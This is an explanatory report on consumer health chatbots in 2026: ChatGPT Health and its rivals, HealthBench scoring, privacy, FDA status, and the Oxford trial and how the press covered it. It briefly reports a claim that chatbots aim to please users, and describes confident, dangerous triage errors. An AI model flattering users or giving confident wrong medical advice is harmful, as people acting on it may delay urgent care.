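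The disclaimer also matters legally. US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that a manufacturer's marketing alone doesn't determine intended use, because the FDA may also consider a product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it. In Sweden, Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer reached a similar view of EU law in *When AI Becomes a Health Advisor* (2026). They consider ChatGPT Health plainly a medical device, and suspect that OpenAI worded the disclaimer to avoid that classification and the accompanying rules on data quality and bias.

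The FDA showed little interest in regulating tools like ChatGPT Health. On 6 January, the day before OpenAI's announcement, it issued new guidance, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, told Fox Business (*FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*) that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation. He said of ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion", but added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. In March he told Healthcare Brew (*FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the ‘AI revolution’ at the agency*, 2026) that society had decided to accept the risk of occasional inaccurate medical information from such tools.

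The agency's written position is stricter than his remarks. Congress exempted decision-support software from the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that its recommendations go to a health professional. The 29 January version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition. The agency can still choose not to enforce the rules where it judges the risk to be low. Makary's approach therefore depends on treating ChatGPT's answers as information and not as recommendations, which is difficult when ChatGPT tells someone to see a doctor that day.

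### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI said it had worked for two years with more than 260 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries and commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times. It used their judgements to build HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that it released in May 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Health to answer users’ medical questions* (2026), the physicians wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria, or about ten per conversation.

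A model reads a conversation and writes a reply to the user's last message. A second model then marks whether the reply meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's procedure with GPT-4 as the grader, describes the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The score for a conversation is the total points for all the criteria met, divided by the most points a reply could earn.

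Suppose a user describes a sudden, severe headache, and the physicians have written three criteria for the reply: it tells the user to get emergency care (10 points), it asks about other symptoms (5 points), and it suggests waiting to see if painkillers help (−8 points). A reply that only tells the user to get emergency care scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. A reply that asks about other symptoms but suggests taking painkillers and waiting scores −3 out of 15, or −20%. The benchmark's overall score is the average across conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

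This is a much better test of health advice than a multiple-choice exam. It can show whether a reply contains what physicians think it should, including a question back to the user or a clear instruction to seek care, and developers can use it to compare models. But every conversation counts equally, so a good average can hide bad replies to emergencies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than the averages and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

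Other researchers have questioned the criteria themselves. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that physicians chose and weighted them without any formal link to medical evidence. *Position* (2026) suggests that this matters less than it might. It compared the criteria in a newer version, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines, which supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted only 28. However, it did not check the original criteria, and it used a language model for much of the work.

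HealthBench's larger omission is that no user reads the replies, so it can't measure whether a person understood, remembered or acted on them. A model earns points for asking a good question, but no one answers it. Many Oxford participants left a correct diagnosis out of their answers even though the chatbot had mentioned it, and a benchmark that grades only replies would miss this. OpenAI's announcement gave no HealthBench score for ChatGPT Health and described no trial in which members of the public used it to make decisions.

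### Rival products

By mid-March 2026, three other large companies had opened similar services in the United States.

| Product | First opened | Who could use it in mid-March | Main sources of health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 7 January | People admitted from a waitlist, outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | b.well, Apple Health, wellness apps |
| Claude's health connections | January | US subscribers to two paid plans | HealthEx, Function, Apple Health, Android Health Connect |
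| Amazon Health AI | January | One Medical members, and others admitted from a waitlist | State health information exchanges |
| Copilot Health | 12 March | English-speaking US adults admitted from a waitlist | HealthEx, wearable devices, lab results |

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described much the same purpose as OpenAI: summarizing a medical history, explaining test results and preparing questions for a doctor. It also promised not to train on users' health data. Fowler gave Claude his watch data too and got grades between C and B−.

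Amazon's service can book appointments, manage prescriptions and connect users to clinicians, as well as answer questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care*. Access to clinicians could help with a problem the Oxford trial exposed, since a nurse or doctor can correct a user who has misjudged how serious their symptoms are. PPC Land's *Amazon's Health AI agent is now on its website and app* (2026) reports that Amazon started with members of One Medical, its primary care business, and opened a waitlist on its main website on 10 March, with a plan to reach all US customers within weeks.

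Microsoft used the most ambitious language. Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* that the company presented Copilot Health as a step towards "medical superintelligence", combining a general physician's breadth with a specialist's depth. More than 230 physicians from 24 countries had contributed to its safety and clinical review. Google had signed its own agreement with b.well in October 2025 but had not yet added a dedicated health section to its Gemini chatbot.

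### Privacy objections

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, does not protect the copies of medical records that patients put into ChatGPT. The law binds healthcare providers and insurers, and OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, that it does not apply to the product. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told The Record in *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* that only OpenAI's promises would protect the data, and that the company could change its terms at any time. Her concern has a recent precedent in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, when its customers' data went up for sale.

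Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about advertising, which OpenAI was then exploring, and about police requests for data on reproductive health. OpenAI says on its help page that it won't use health data for ads. Encryption and separate storage don't protect records from a court order, however. Axios noted that news organizations suing OpenAI over copyright had already obtained millions of ChatGPT logs, including some from chats that users had expected the company to delete.

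Geoghegan's warning about changing terms proved correct within the year. In January, OpenAI had ruled out training on any conversation in Health. In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, the company still promises not to train foundation models on the data that users sync from their records and apps. But it may now use conversations that refer to this data to improve its models, and those conversations can create memories that personalize future chats. Users can turn both off.

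### A patient safety group's warning

On 21 January, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the American patient safety organization ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its ten health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to electronic records. Healthcare Innovation reported the ranking that day in *Chatbot Misuse Tops ECRI's Health Technology Hazard List* (2026). ECRI was concerned that chatbots sound like experts even when they are wrong, and that patients and staff increasingly rely on them although nobody has validated them for healthcare. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* says that chatbots have suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

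The ranking is limited evidence about ChatGPT Health. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested only general chatbots and deliberately excluded products designed for health, including ChatGPT Health. ECRI also ranks hazards by how urgent its experts consider them, which may not match how often they cause harm. In the most detailed example it published, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode over a surgical patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns, but few members of the public would ask about that.

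ECRI advised people to check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. That is sensible for a blood test result, which can usually wait for an appointment, but less useful to someone deciding whether to contact a doctor at all.

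## Publication and worldwide news coverage, February 2026

*Nature Medicine* published the Oxford trial on Monday 9 February, less than three weeks after ECRI's warning about chatbots. The university and the journal's publisher, Springer Nature, each issued a press release. Much of that week's coverage drew on one or both, and differences between the releases help explain which outlets got which facts right.

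### Two press releases

Bean and three of the trial's other authors wrote the university's release, which the Oxford Internet Institute posted on 9 February with the subtitle "Study finds AI chatbots less helpful than search engines for medical advice". The university's main website published the release a day later without that subtitle and referred to the paper by the title of its 2025 preprint.

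The release relies on quotations and contains no scores, nor does it name the three models. Payne's quotation became the best known. She said AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician" and that asking an LLM about symptoms can be "dangerous", because it may get the diagnosis wrong or miss an emergency.

Bean and Mahdi talked mainly about testing. Bean said that interacting with people is a challenge "even for top LLMs", and that developers need robust tests to understand how people can use the technology. Mahdi called the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance a "wake-up call for AI developers and regulators". He also repeated his 2025 argument that developers should test chatbots with real users, as drug companies test new medicines in clinical trials.

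The comparison with medicines has a weakness, because a drug company sells the same compound that it tested, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI had already phased out GPT-4o by the time most people read about the result. Developers would have to repeat such a trial for each major new model, or at least often enough to notice a change. Mahdi's team plans to run a similar study over time and in other countries and languages, according to Reuters.

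Springer Nature's release, which Scimex carries, is more cautious. It opens by saying that LLMs "may not help" the public make better health decisions. It names all three models and gives their scores alone and with participants. It describes the participants' results as "no better than the control group", which is true, but a reporter who had only this release could not have known that chatbot users did worse at naming conditions.

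### From the agencies to the rest of the world

Reuters sent out *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026) from London on 9 February. Malaysia's The Star ran the story under the agency's headline, and outlets in Pakistan and Vietnam ran it too. Reuters used the publisher's figures and quoted Mahdi on the "huge gap" between AI's potential and what happens when people use it. It also listed the US government among the trial's funders, although the university's release names no American agency.

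Agence France-Presse (AFP) combined the publisher's figures with Payne's two sentences from the university. A Kenyan site published AFP's article as *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), and the South African channel eNCA used the same headline. In Turkey, Daily Sabah published it as *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. The two headlines give quite different impressions of the same article, because the first describes the chatbots' replies and the second describes the comparison that the researchers designed the trial to make.

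AFP also reported that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, a figure it took from the researchers. Going by KFF's polls, the figure was right in mid-2024 but too low by 2026.

The Australian Associated Press (AAP) had the most dramatic opening, in which Dudley-Nicholson wrote that chatbots "can provide deadly medical advice" and that two men who asked about a brain bleed had received opposite guidance. The two were study participants reading about an invented student, and neither had a brain bleed. She also wrote that ChatGPT handles 230 million health questions a day, but OpenAI's figure was for people per week. She reported that the models, working alone, named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. That is GPT-4o's score, but she paired it with the three-model average for choosing the right action.

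The BBC's report, Gudge's *Using AI for medical advice 'dangerous', study finds*, followed on 10 February. It relied on the university's release, and so named no models and gave no scores. Gudge also wrote, incorrectly, that some participants used traditional methods "such as seeing a GP". The mistake may have come from the release, which mentions seeing a GP as one of the actions participants could recommend. It is serious because it turns a comparison between chatbots and search engines into one between chatbots and doctors. iAfrica repeated it, reporting that participants without a chatbot relied on methods "including consulting a general practitioner".

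Payne's sentence about the role of the physician appears in the AFP, AAP and BBC reports and in The Global Filipino Magazine's *People using AI for symptom checks often get the diagnosis wrong*. 404 Media put it directly under its headline. Several outlets paraphrased it. A photo caption in the AAP story reads "AI isn't ready to replace GPs", and iAfrica reported that Payne found AI is not yet ready to replace physicians. Payne was talking about a role that chatbots might take on, and she did not mention replacing anyone.

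Her view of AI is less negative than the quotation suggests. In a later essay for Gavi, she wrote that chatbots should not yet be diagnosing people or deciding where they go for help, but that AI has a place in healthcare. She compared today's chatbots to secretaries, good at summarizing records and drafting referral letters.

News outlets reported the researchers' recommendation about testing less widely than their warning. The Australian eye-care magazine mivision (2026) printed Mahdi's comparison with clinical trials. Reuters, AFP and the BBC reported that chatbots had done badly, but left out the comparison and did not say what the researchers wanted developers to do about it.

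The BBC added an explanation from Mahdi. GMX's *AI chatbots give users inaccurate and inconsistent medical advice* quotes him telling the broadcaster that people "share information gradually" and leave things out. When the chatbot then listed three possible conditions, participants had to guess which one fitted.

ConsumerAffairs' *'Dr. AI' may not be the most reliable source of medical advice* also borrowed that explanation but otherwise described a different study. According to the article, the researchers examined chatbots' answers to common health questions and found that the models misread medical guidelines even when they cited credible sources, whereas the Oxford team did not audit citations.

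### Four claims compared with the results

Four descriptions of the trial recur in the coverage, and two of them came from the authors.

| Claim | Who made it | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "No better than other methods" | Reuters, in its headline | Yes. Chatbot users chose the right action about as often as the control group. They did worse at naming conditions, so the claim is slightly too kind. |
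| "Less helpful than search engines" | Bean and colleagues, in the release's subtitle | In part. This holds for naming conditions but not for choosing what to do. The control group could also use other sources, though most people in it used a search engine. |
| "Dangerous" | Payne, whose word Gudge reported in the headline | In part. Some replies could have endangered a real patient, but chatbot users chose the right action no less often than the control group. |
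| "Terrible doctors" | 404 Media, in its headline | Not directly. No group in the trial consulted a doctor. |

The word "dangerous" drew the most criticism. In *BBC*, a post to the global health forum he coordinates, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) pointed out that neither "danger" nor "dangerous" appears in the paper. Payne had used the word in the press release, so the BBC's quotation marks were accurate, but the headline attributed it to the study. He also quoted the paper's summary, which is clearer than either release. It states that chatbot users did no better than the control group at "assessing clinical acuity", meaning how urgent a case is, and were "worse at identifying relevant conditions".

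The best evidence for calling chatbots dangerous comes from individual conversations. In the brain haemorrhage case, GPT-4o told one participant to rest in a dark room, advice that could kill a real patient. Some errors had nothing to do with how participants described their symptoms. According to 404 Media, chatbots gave people in Britain part of an American phone number or suggested calling the Australian emergency number. But these examples don't show that a chatbot is more dangerous than a search engine. That would require evidence that chatbot users chose the right action less often, which the trial didn't find.

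The phrase "terrible doctors" may also have come from the researchers. Bean and colleagues write on the project's web page that "chatbots still make terrible doctors", but the page is dated only 2026, so they may have taken the phrase from 404 Media. The models' own record in choosing an action would be poor for a doctor, but the team published no score for doctors working through the same cases under the same conditions.

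Even careful readers could miss that the trial had two results. Lumley, the Auckland biostatistician, summed it up by saying that the chatbots "weren't any worse than unaided lay people, but they weren't any better either." That is true of deciding what to do, but people without a chatbot did better at naming conditions, as Heise online and Science News both reported. The control group also wasn't quite "unaided," since its members could look things up.

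Science News, though, gave the wrong impression of why the results were poor. In its subheading, it blamed "how volunteers prompted" the chatbots, although its article also mentioned incorrect and misleading replies.

### Which models, how old, and how good on their own

Few reports included all the information readers needed to interpret the result. Readers needed to know which models the researchers had tested, and when, to judge whether the result still applied in February 2026. To understand the result itself, they also needed to know how well the same models had done without a member of the public involved.

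| Report | Named the models? | Mentioned their age? | Said how they did alone on the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | All three | No | Yes |
| AFP | All three | No | No, only that chatbots do well in exams |
| AAP, by Dudley-Nicholson | All three | No | Yes |
| BBC, by Gudge | None | No | No, only that chatbots do well in tests |
| New York Times, in The Star | ChatGPT and Llama, but not Command R+ | Yes | Yes |
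| Science News | All three | Yes | Yes |
| heise online | All three | Yes | Yes |

None of the three news agencies, the BBC or the press releases mentioned the models' age. Bean's phrase "top LLMs" may have misled people, because it was accurate when the team ran the trial but out of date when the journal published the study. Gudge turned it into "even the top performing LLMs" in a report that gave readers no way to know the models were from 2024.

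A reader who learns that people using chatbots identified the condition a third of the time, but not how the chatbots did on their own, may conclude that the chatbots know very little medicine. AFP partly avoided giving this impression by describing a "communication breakdown" and explaining that participants often left out relevant information, or misunderstood or ignored the advice.

National Public Radio in the United States returned to the trial a month later. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reported that participants identified the condition about a third of the time and that 43% made the right decision about what to do. She did not mention the control group, which made the right decision about as often without a chatbot. That omission makes the 43% look like evidence that chatbots mislead people.

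Riddle also reported that the participant who described the headache in less alarming terms was told to take aspirin. In the exchange that The Star printed, GPT-4o suggested "over-the-counter pain relief" without naming a drug. The difference matters because the case was a brain haemorrhage, and aspirin makes it harder for blood to clot.

### Comment from outside the team

David Shaw, a bioethicist at Maastricht University, told AFP that the trial was "a very important study" because it highlighted the risks that chatbots pose to the public. He advised people to trust only reliable sources of medical information, such as the NHS. This is sensible general advice, but the trial gives it little support. Some people in the control group chose to use the NHS website, yet the group as a whole still picked the wrong action more than half the time. The published accounts don't give separate scores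 for those who used the NHS website.

Scott Lucas, who oversees device safety at ECRI, told Science News that relying solely on an LLM's output is not safe. He understood the appeal, since a chatbot can give specific advice on almost exactly the question someone asked. He thought better models and more experienced users might eventually close the communication gap. Michelle Li, who studies medical AI at Harvard Medical School, said the trial confirmed concerns that machine learning researchers had long discussed.

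The Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' assessments of new research for journalists, gave German reporters an assessment it had requested from Ute Schmid, a director of the Bavarian digital research institute bidt. The institute's *Health advice from a chatbot* lists the outlets that used her assessment, which range from the tabloid Bild to the doctors' journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt. So the outside comment, like the authors' quotations, often reached several newspapers from a single source.

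Schmid, who did not think people should avoid chatbots, argued that a specialized, quality-assured one could help them decide whether to visit a surgery or an emergency department. She suggested that Germany's statutory health insurers could offer such a chatbot and GPs could recommend it. Kerstin Denecke, a professor at the Bern University of Applied Sciences, told heise online that it should take a structured history, recognize emergencies reliably, state its limits openly, and avoid making diagnoses. Her list fits the trial's findings well, since the models were already good at suggesting diagnoses but much worse at asking questions and judging urgency.

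David Chandler, who runs a British charity for people with psoriasis, objected to the tone of the coverage. In *BBC* (Chandler, 2026), a reply to Pakenham-Walsh, he warned that an "overheated narrative" could stifle the benefits of AI by presenting it as uniformly harmful. He compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which is useful as long as the driver keeps watching the road. But he also thought that current chatbots aim to please the reader, and that people find it hard to tell their accurate statements from misleading ones. The Oxford participants had the same difficulty, which is a problem for his analogy, because someone with an unfamiliar symptom may have no way to notice wrong advice as a driver would notice a closed road.

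Speaking to Riddle in March, two American doctors defended patients' use of chatbots. Robert Wachter, who had already argued that the alternative is often nothing, said he encourages patients to use them and that their advice is better than "what you would get from your second cousin". Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies, but recommends it just before or after an appointment, when it can help a patient understand a condition and make better use of the doctor's time. All ten cases in the Oxford trial were about what to do before seeing anyone, so its results don't contradict his advice.

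### What the companies said

Reuters reported on 9 February that OpenAI, Meta and Cohere had not responded to its requests for comment. OpenAI did reply to the New York Times, which ran a long feature on the trial, *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (Rosenbluth, 2026). Meta did not respond to the newspaper, and the article doesn't mention Cohere. None of the other reports quotes a reply from either company. The Star reprinted the New York Times feature on 11 March.

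OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the results, but argued that the company had phased out the model used in the trial and that the models now behind ChatGPT were significantly better at answering health questions. The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to hallucinate (state false things as fact) or to make errors in potentially urgent situations. Current models were also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

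The last figure concerns a weakness seen in the trial, where the chatbots seldom asked the questions a doctor would have asked. But OpenAI gave the newspaper only a ratio, not how often the old or new models asked questions. If the old model asked a question in one reply out of 50, the new ones would still do so in only about one in eight. More questions would also do little to help participants who had the right diagnosis on the screen but left it out of their answer. OpenAI cited no test in which members of the public used the newer models to make decisions.

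Mahdi in effect answered OpenAI in comments to Science News. He said the models were already so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve, and that the problem was "interaction with people". His argument is convincing for naming conditions, which the models did very well on their own, but less convincing for choosing what to do, where a better model could do much better.

OpenAI made the same argument to Riddle in March, saying that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since dealt with some of the concerns.

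### The link to ChatGPT Health

The researchers ran the trial more than a year before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, so they could not have tested it. Dudley-Nicholson introduced the trial as coming "one month after" that announcement. She did not claim that the researchers had tested the product, and she named the three models further down. But a reader who stopped early could easily have taken the trial as an evaluation of ChatGPT Health. Science News mentioned ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate OpenAI product for healthcare organizations.

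GMX presented the opposite view, quoting Bertalan Mesko, editor of The Medical Futurist. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released health versions of their chatbots and said these would "definitely yield different results in a similar study". No one had yet tested them in such a study.

Riddle began her report with companies launching platforms designed for healthcare, then described the Oxford trial together with a newer study from Mount Sinai in New York. The Mount Sinai researchers had tested ChatGPT Health, using written cases and no members of the public. Riddle didn't name the product, so listeners couldn't tell from her report that the two studies had tested different versions of ChatGPT in different ways.

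## How the chief medical officer and doctors responded, first half of 2026

At a Medical Journalists' Association event in early March 2026, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, answered a question about people using LLMs such as ChatGPT to explain their symptoms. *Nature Medicine* had published the Oxford trial less than four weeks earlier. *GPs forced to ‘undo’ incorrect AI information patients read*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, reports his answer at length.

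### What Whitty said

Whitty said the models were "not good enough" for many of the problems people face. He was most concerned about people with several conditions, people with rare diseases, and people from ethnic groups with a different pattern of disease. He said most models are also "remarkably bad" at saying they don't know, or that an answer has only a 10% chance of being right. As a result, he said, they are "often both confident and wrong", whereas the government and the medical profession tell the public how uncertain their information is.

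Whitty described a GP with very little time having to "undo" the wrong information an LLM had given a patient. He expected the models to "get a lot better", but said that for now we don't know which of their answers are accurate.

Pulse's undated article says only that Whitty spoke "last week", but it almost certainly covers his annual lecture, which the Medical Journalists' Association dates to 5 March. The article does not mention the Oxford trial. Journalists later set his remarks beside research that he does not cite in Pulse's account. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* paired them with the Mount Sinai test, and Awuah (2026), in *Should you really trust health advice from an AI chatbot?*, paired them with the Oxford trial. Whitty's interest in uncertainty also predates the journal article. HIFA's *Why health misinformation spreads* (2025) has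 extracts from a *BMJ* report of an October 2025 lecture in which he argued that doctors can win the battle against misinformation if they are honest about uncertainty.

Pulse's report gives no figures for how often GPs have to correct a chatbot. Awuah's article gives an example of the kind of error Whitty meant. Abi, a woman from Manchester with health anxiety, hit her back on a rock while hiking and felt severe pressure spreading into her stomach. According to ChatGPT, she had punctured an organ and needed to go to A&E straight away. She went home after three hours in the waiting room, when the pain was easing. The diagnosis was confident and wrong, but the advice to go to A&E is easier to defend, since a doctor might well want to examine someone with those symptoms after a fall. ChatGPT had done better when Abi suspected a urinary tract infection. On its advice, she went to a pharmacist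 and got an antibiotic.

Awuah also describes a test of five chatbots, led by Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California, in which more than half the answers were problematic. Tiller said, much as Whitty had, that chatbots give "very confident, very authoritative responses". But the researchers had worded their questions to invite misinformation, so the test didn't measure how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use.

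### Overconfident models or failed conversations

Whitty was describing models that lack the right answer and give no sign of it. In their March commentary, Payne and colleagues at Oxford instead blame bad advice on a failure of communication between human and machine. The trial's models usually did have the right answer, at least about what was wrong, but the participants didn't end up with it.

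Both explanations could be right, partly because they concern different patients. The Oxford team mostly used common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia. We can't tell from their results how a model would handle someone with diabetes, heart failure and a new cough, the sort of patient Whitty was worried about.

On what to do next, the trial supports Whitty better than the researchers' commentary suggests. When tested without a user, the models chose the right action only 56% of the time. Helen Salisbury, a GP writing for BMJ Future Health (2026) in May, argued that judging risk is harder than reaching a diagnosis, which fits those scores well. She gave 43% as the rate of correct advice, but that was how often participants chose the right action after using a chatbot. She also thought that LLMs lack the clinical reasoning to set aside distracting details, but the Oxford cases included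 such details and the models still named a relevant condition nearly every time.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is overconfidence, developers need models that give accurate confidence levels, so that about one in ten of the answers rated at 10% are correct. If the problem is the conversation between user and chatbot, improving a model's knowledge or lowering its confidence won't help much. Developers would need to build chatbots that ask for missing facts and make the most important point hard to overlook, and test them with members of the public.

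Whitty's remedy might have helped the Oxford participants somewhat. They seemed unable to tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, and a rough likelihood for each would have given them some guidance. But if a chatbot had told the student with the headache that he had a 90% chance of a migraine and a 10% chance of a brain haemorrhage, he might reasonably have concluded that he had a migraine and gone to bed, even though a 10% chance of a brain haemorrhage is more than enough reason to go to hospital. When a chatbot used for triage gives an uncertain diagnosis, it also has to recommend what to do.

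Margaret McCartney, a GP in Glasgow, suggested to Awuah that people may find it hard to doubt a chatbot because its advice seems supportive and personal, while a website has many features that help a reader judge its reliability. Mahdi told Awuah that participants who searched the web largely ended up on the NHS website and "were better prepared". They did name conditions better, but they were no better at deciding where to seek help.

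### Secretary or physician

Payne had said in February that AI was not ready for the physician's role. On 20 March, Payne, Bean, Mahdi and Alasdair Purves, a medical student, published a commentary in the online magazine BJGP Life on what they thought AI should do instead. They considered LLMs useful for reorganizing information that someone already has, such as by writing up a consultation, drafting a referral letter or condensing a long record. They did not think LLMs were ready to tell patients unsupervised what their symptoms mean, which involves producing a new clinical interpretation and may have high stakes. They also wrote that new technology often adds to the strain on an overstretched health service at first.

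The trial supports only the second half of this argument. None of its participants used a chatbot to summarize notes or write letters, and the authors cite no other work. They say transcription tools are already becoming mainstream, which shows that doctors want them but not that they are accurate.

There is some evidence that doctors miss errors in AI-written notes. Science for ME's *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a thread on a patient forum, quotes a news report on problems that Healthwatch England found with AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into notes. One patient's scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating around her nerves, but the AI summary said that she had demyelination, which can lead to multiple sclerosis. The hospital corrected the record after she queried it, but she works in the NHS, and a patient without her training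 might not have noticed. Healthwatch also found that patients had spotted errors their GPs missed. Digital Health Insights describes another study, in which LLMs tended to accept false claims if they appeared in what looked like a real clinical note. If no one catches such a claim, it can pass from the note into a discharge summary and then into a care plan.

These reports do not establish how often AI scribes make mistakes, or whether tired doctors typing their own notes make fewer, but they do show that secretarial errors can be serious. Summarizing also takes some clinical judgement about what to leave out.

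Others have argued that because AI is good with records, it should do the physician's job too. In September, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that a doctor with six minutes can't review a thousand-page medical record but AI can, according to *RFK Jr. Wants You to See A Chatbot Not Your Doctor* (2026), a critical article by the campaign group Defend Public Health. He concluded that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Payne and colleagues' definition of secretarial work covers reading the record but not giving a second opinion.

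Their argument is stronger if it rests on who checks the output. A doctor who was in the room can compare an AI summary with what the patient said, though some don't look closely enough. Someone at home asking about chest pain usually can't check the answer and may act on it within minutes.

### Advice to stay away from chatbots

In February, Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), discussed the Oxford trial and the Mount Sinai test together in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*. He concluded that patients should not use publicly available LLMs for diagnosis or triage at this time. In his view, both studies showed that LLMs do well with a case that someone has already organized but may be unsafe with incomplete or disorganized information. Clinicians learn to work from that kind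 of information, so he expected LLMs to help doctors sooner than the public.

Ranji slightly overstated the performance of the models in the Oxford study when he wrote that they gave accurate triage advice on their own. He also wrote that clinicians are currently better than chatbots at real-world triage, which is plausible, but the Oxford trial did not test this. His UCSF colleague Robert Wachter, by contrast, encourages patients to use chatbots.

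The editors of *eClinicalMedicine*, a Lancet journal, were more alarmed in their March editorial. According to the extracts in HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), they called the current risks of unregulated AI "profound" and said AI performed poorly in supporting clinical decisions, despite good exam results. Their main evidence on ChatGPT Health was the Mount Sinai test. They called for research and regulation, with publicity campaigns and disclaimers in the meantime.

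The disclaimers seem unlikely to have much effect. OpenAI already says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, and told Awuah that ChatGPT should not replace professional medical advice. People still ask it about their symptoms, often because no professional is available that evening. A publicity campaign could be more useful if it told people which symptoms always need urgent care, since they could then act without consulting a chatbot.

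### A guide for people who will use them anyway

A group led from Birmingham assumed that people will keep asking chatbots for medical advice. On 19 February, ten days after the Oxford trial appeared, the group announced the Health Chatbot Users' Guide in the journal *Nature Health* (date from NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*, 2026). Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and the lead author, said that ignoring the use of chatbots "leaves the public to navigate a hazardous information landscape unaided." The University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* describes the aim as harm reduction, which means trying to make a risky activity safer without insisting that people stop. More than 20 institutions are involved, and three members of the public are co-investigators.

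The group is concerned about wrong advice, bias, privacy and chatbots that agree with whatever the user already believes. By mid-March, according to Digital Health Insights, it had provisional "red lines" against entering identifying information, using a chatbot in a medical emergency and asking one to calculate a dose of medicine. The best uses included asking for plain-language explanations, preparing questions for an appointment and checking facts.

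The rule about doses is easy to follow because people know when they are asking about one, but the rule about emergencies is much harder because people often ask a chatbot to find out whether they have an emergency. A student who thinks he has a bad migraine won't believe the rule applies to him. Checking facts is an odd thing to recommend if chatbots are as overconfident as Whitty says. Anyone who followed the privacy rule strictly could not link their medical records to ChatGPT Health, although the guide is mainly about general-purpose chatbots.

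Other organizations have produced similar but shorter advice. The American Medical Association's *AI chatbots for health* offers patients prompts and tells them not to use chatbots in an emergency. *Using AI to better understand health information*, an infographic from healthdirect, a government-funded advice service in Australia, suggests five questions. The first has a blank for the user's symptoms and asks for possible reasons. Another includes the user's age and gender, which gives the chatbot more information. But the blank doesn't show users which details matter, such as how suddenly a headache began. The infographic also warns people not to use AI for diagnosis, although listing possible reasons for someone's symptoms comes close to that.

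Some GPs see helping patients use chatbots as part of their job. In *AI-informed patients*, written for Australian GPs in January, Tan (2026) calls patients who consult AI "a solution, not a problem". She wants doctors to help them use it well and to press for better safeguards. The GP Whitty describes, who has a few minutes to undo a wrong diagnosis, may not have time for that as well.

The Birmingham group had planned to survey experts, approve the final advice and release the guide later in 2026. The University of Birmingham's *The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* lists the project, "Ask smart, stay safe", as active from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027, with funding from the local NHS hospital trust. Alderman was still promoting the approach in November, when the Health Foundation, a British health charity, interviewed him for *From chatbots to clinics: staying 'SMART' about AI for health care*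 (2026).

Whether the health service should teach people to use commercial chatbots is also unsettled. Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, raised the question on 30 November in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), citing the Oxford trial. He wrote that such teaching isn't the NHS's role and that the NHS has no obvious mandate for it, but asked whether it should help anyway, since patients will use the tools regardless. He was also struck by how freely patients share their data. Up to 1.5 million people had opted out of an NHS data-sharing programme by 2016, and he says many of the same patients now paste test results into chatbots run by foreign companies.

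Researchers could fairly easily test the guide's effect on decisions by repeating the Oxford trial, having half the chatbot users read the guide first, and checking whether that half chose the right action more often.

### The plan for a "GP in your pocket"

The government was planning to put a chatbot in the NHS app at the same time as Whitty, who advises it, was warning about them. Pulse reports that ministers want an AI-enabled "GP in your pocket" to handle non-urgent enquiries by 2028, and that a Health Foundation analysis suggested patients might resist it. Payne and colleagues were referring to a similar ambition when they objected to policymakers calling AI a "front door" to healthcare.

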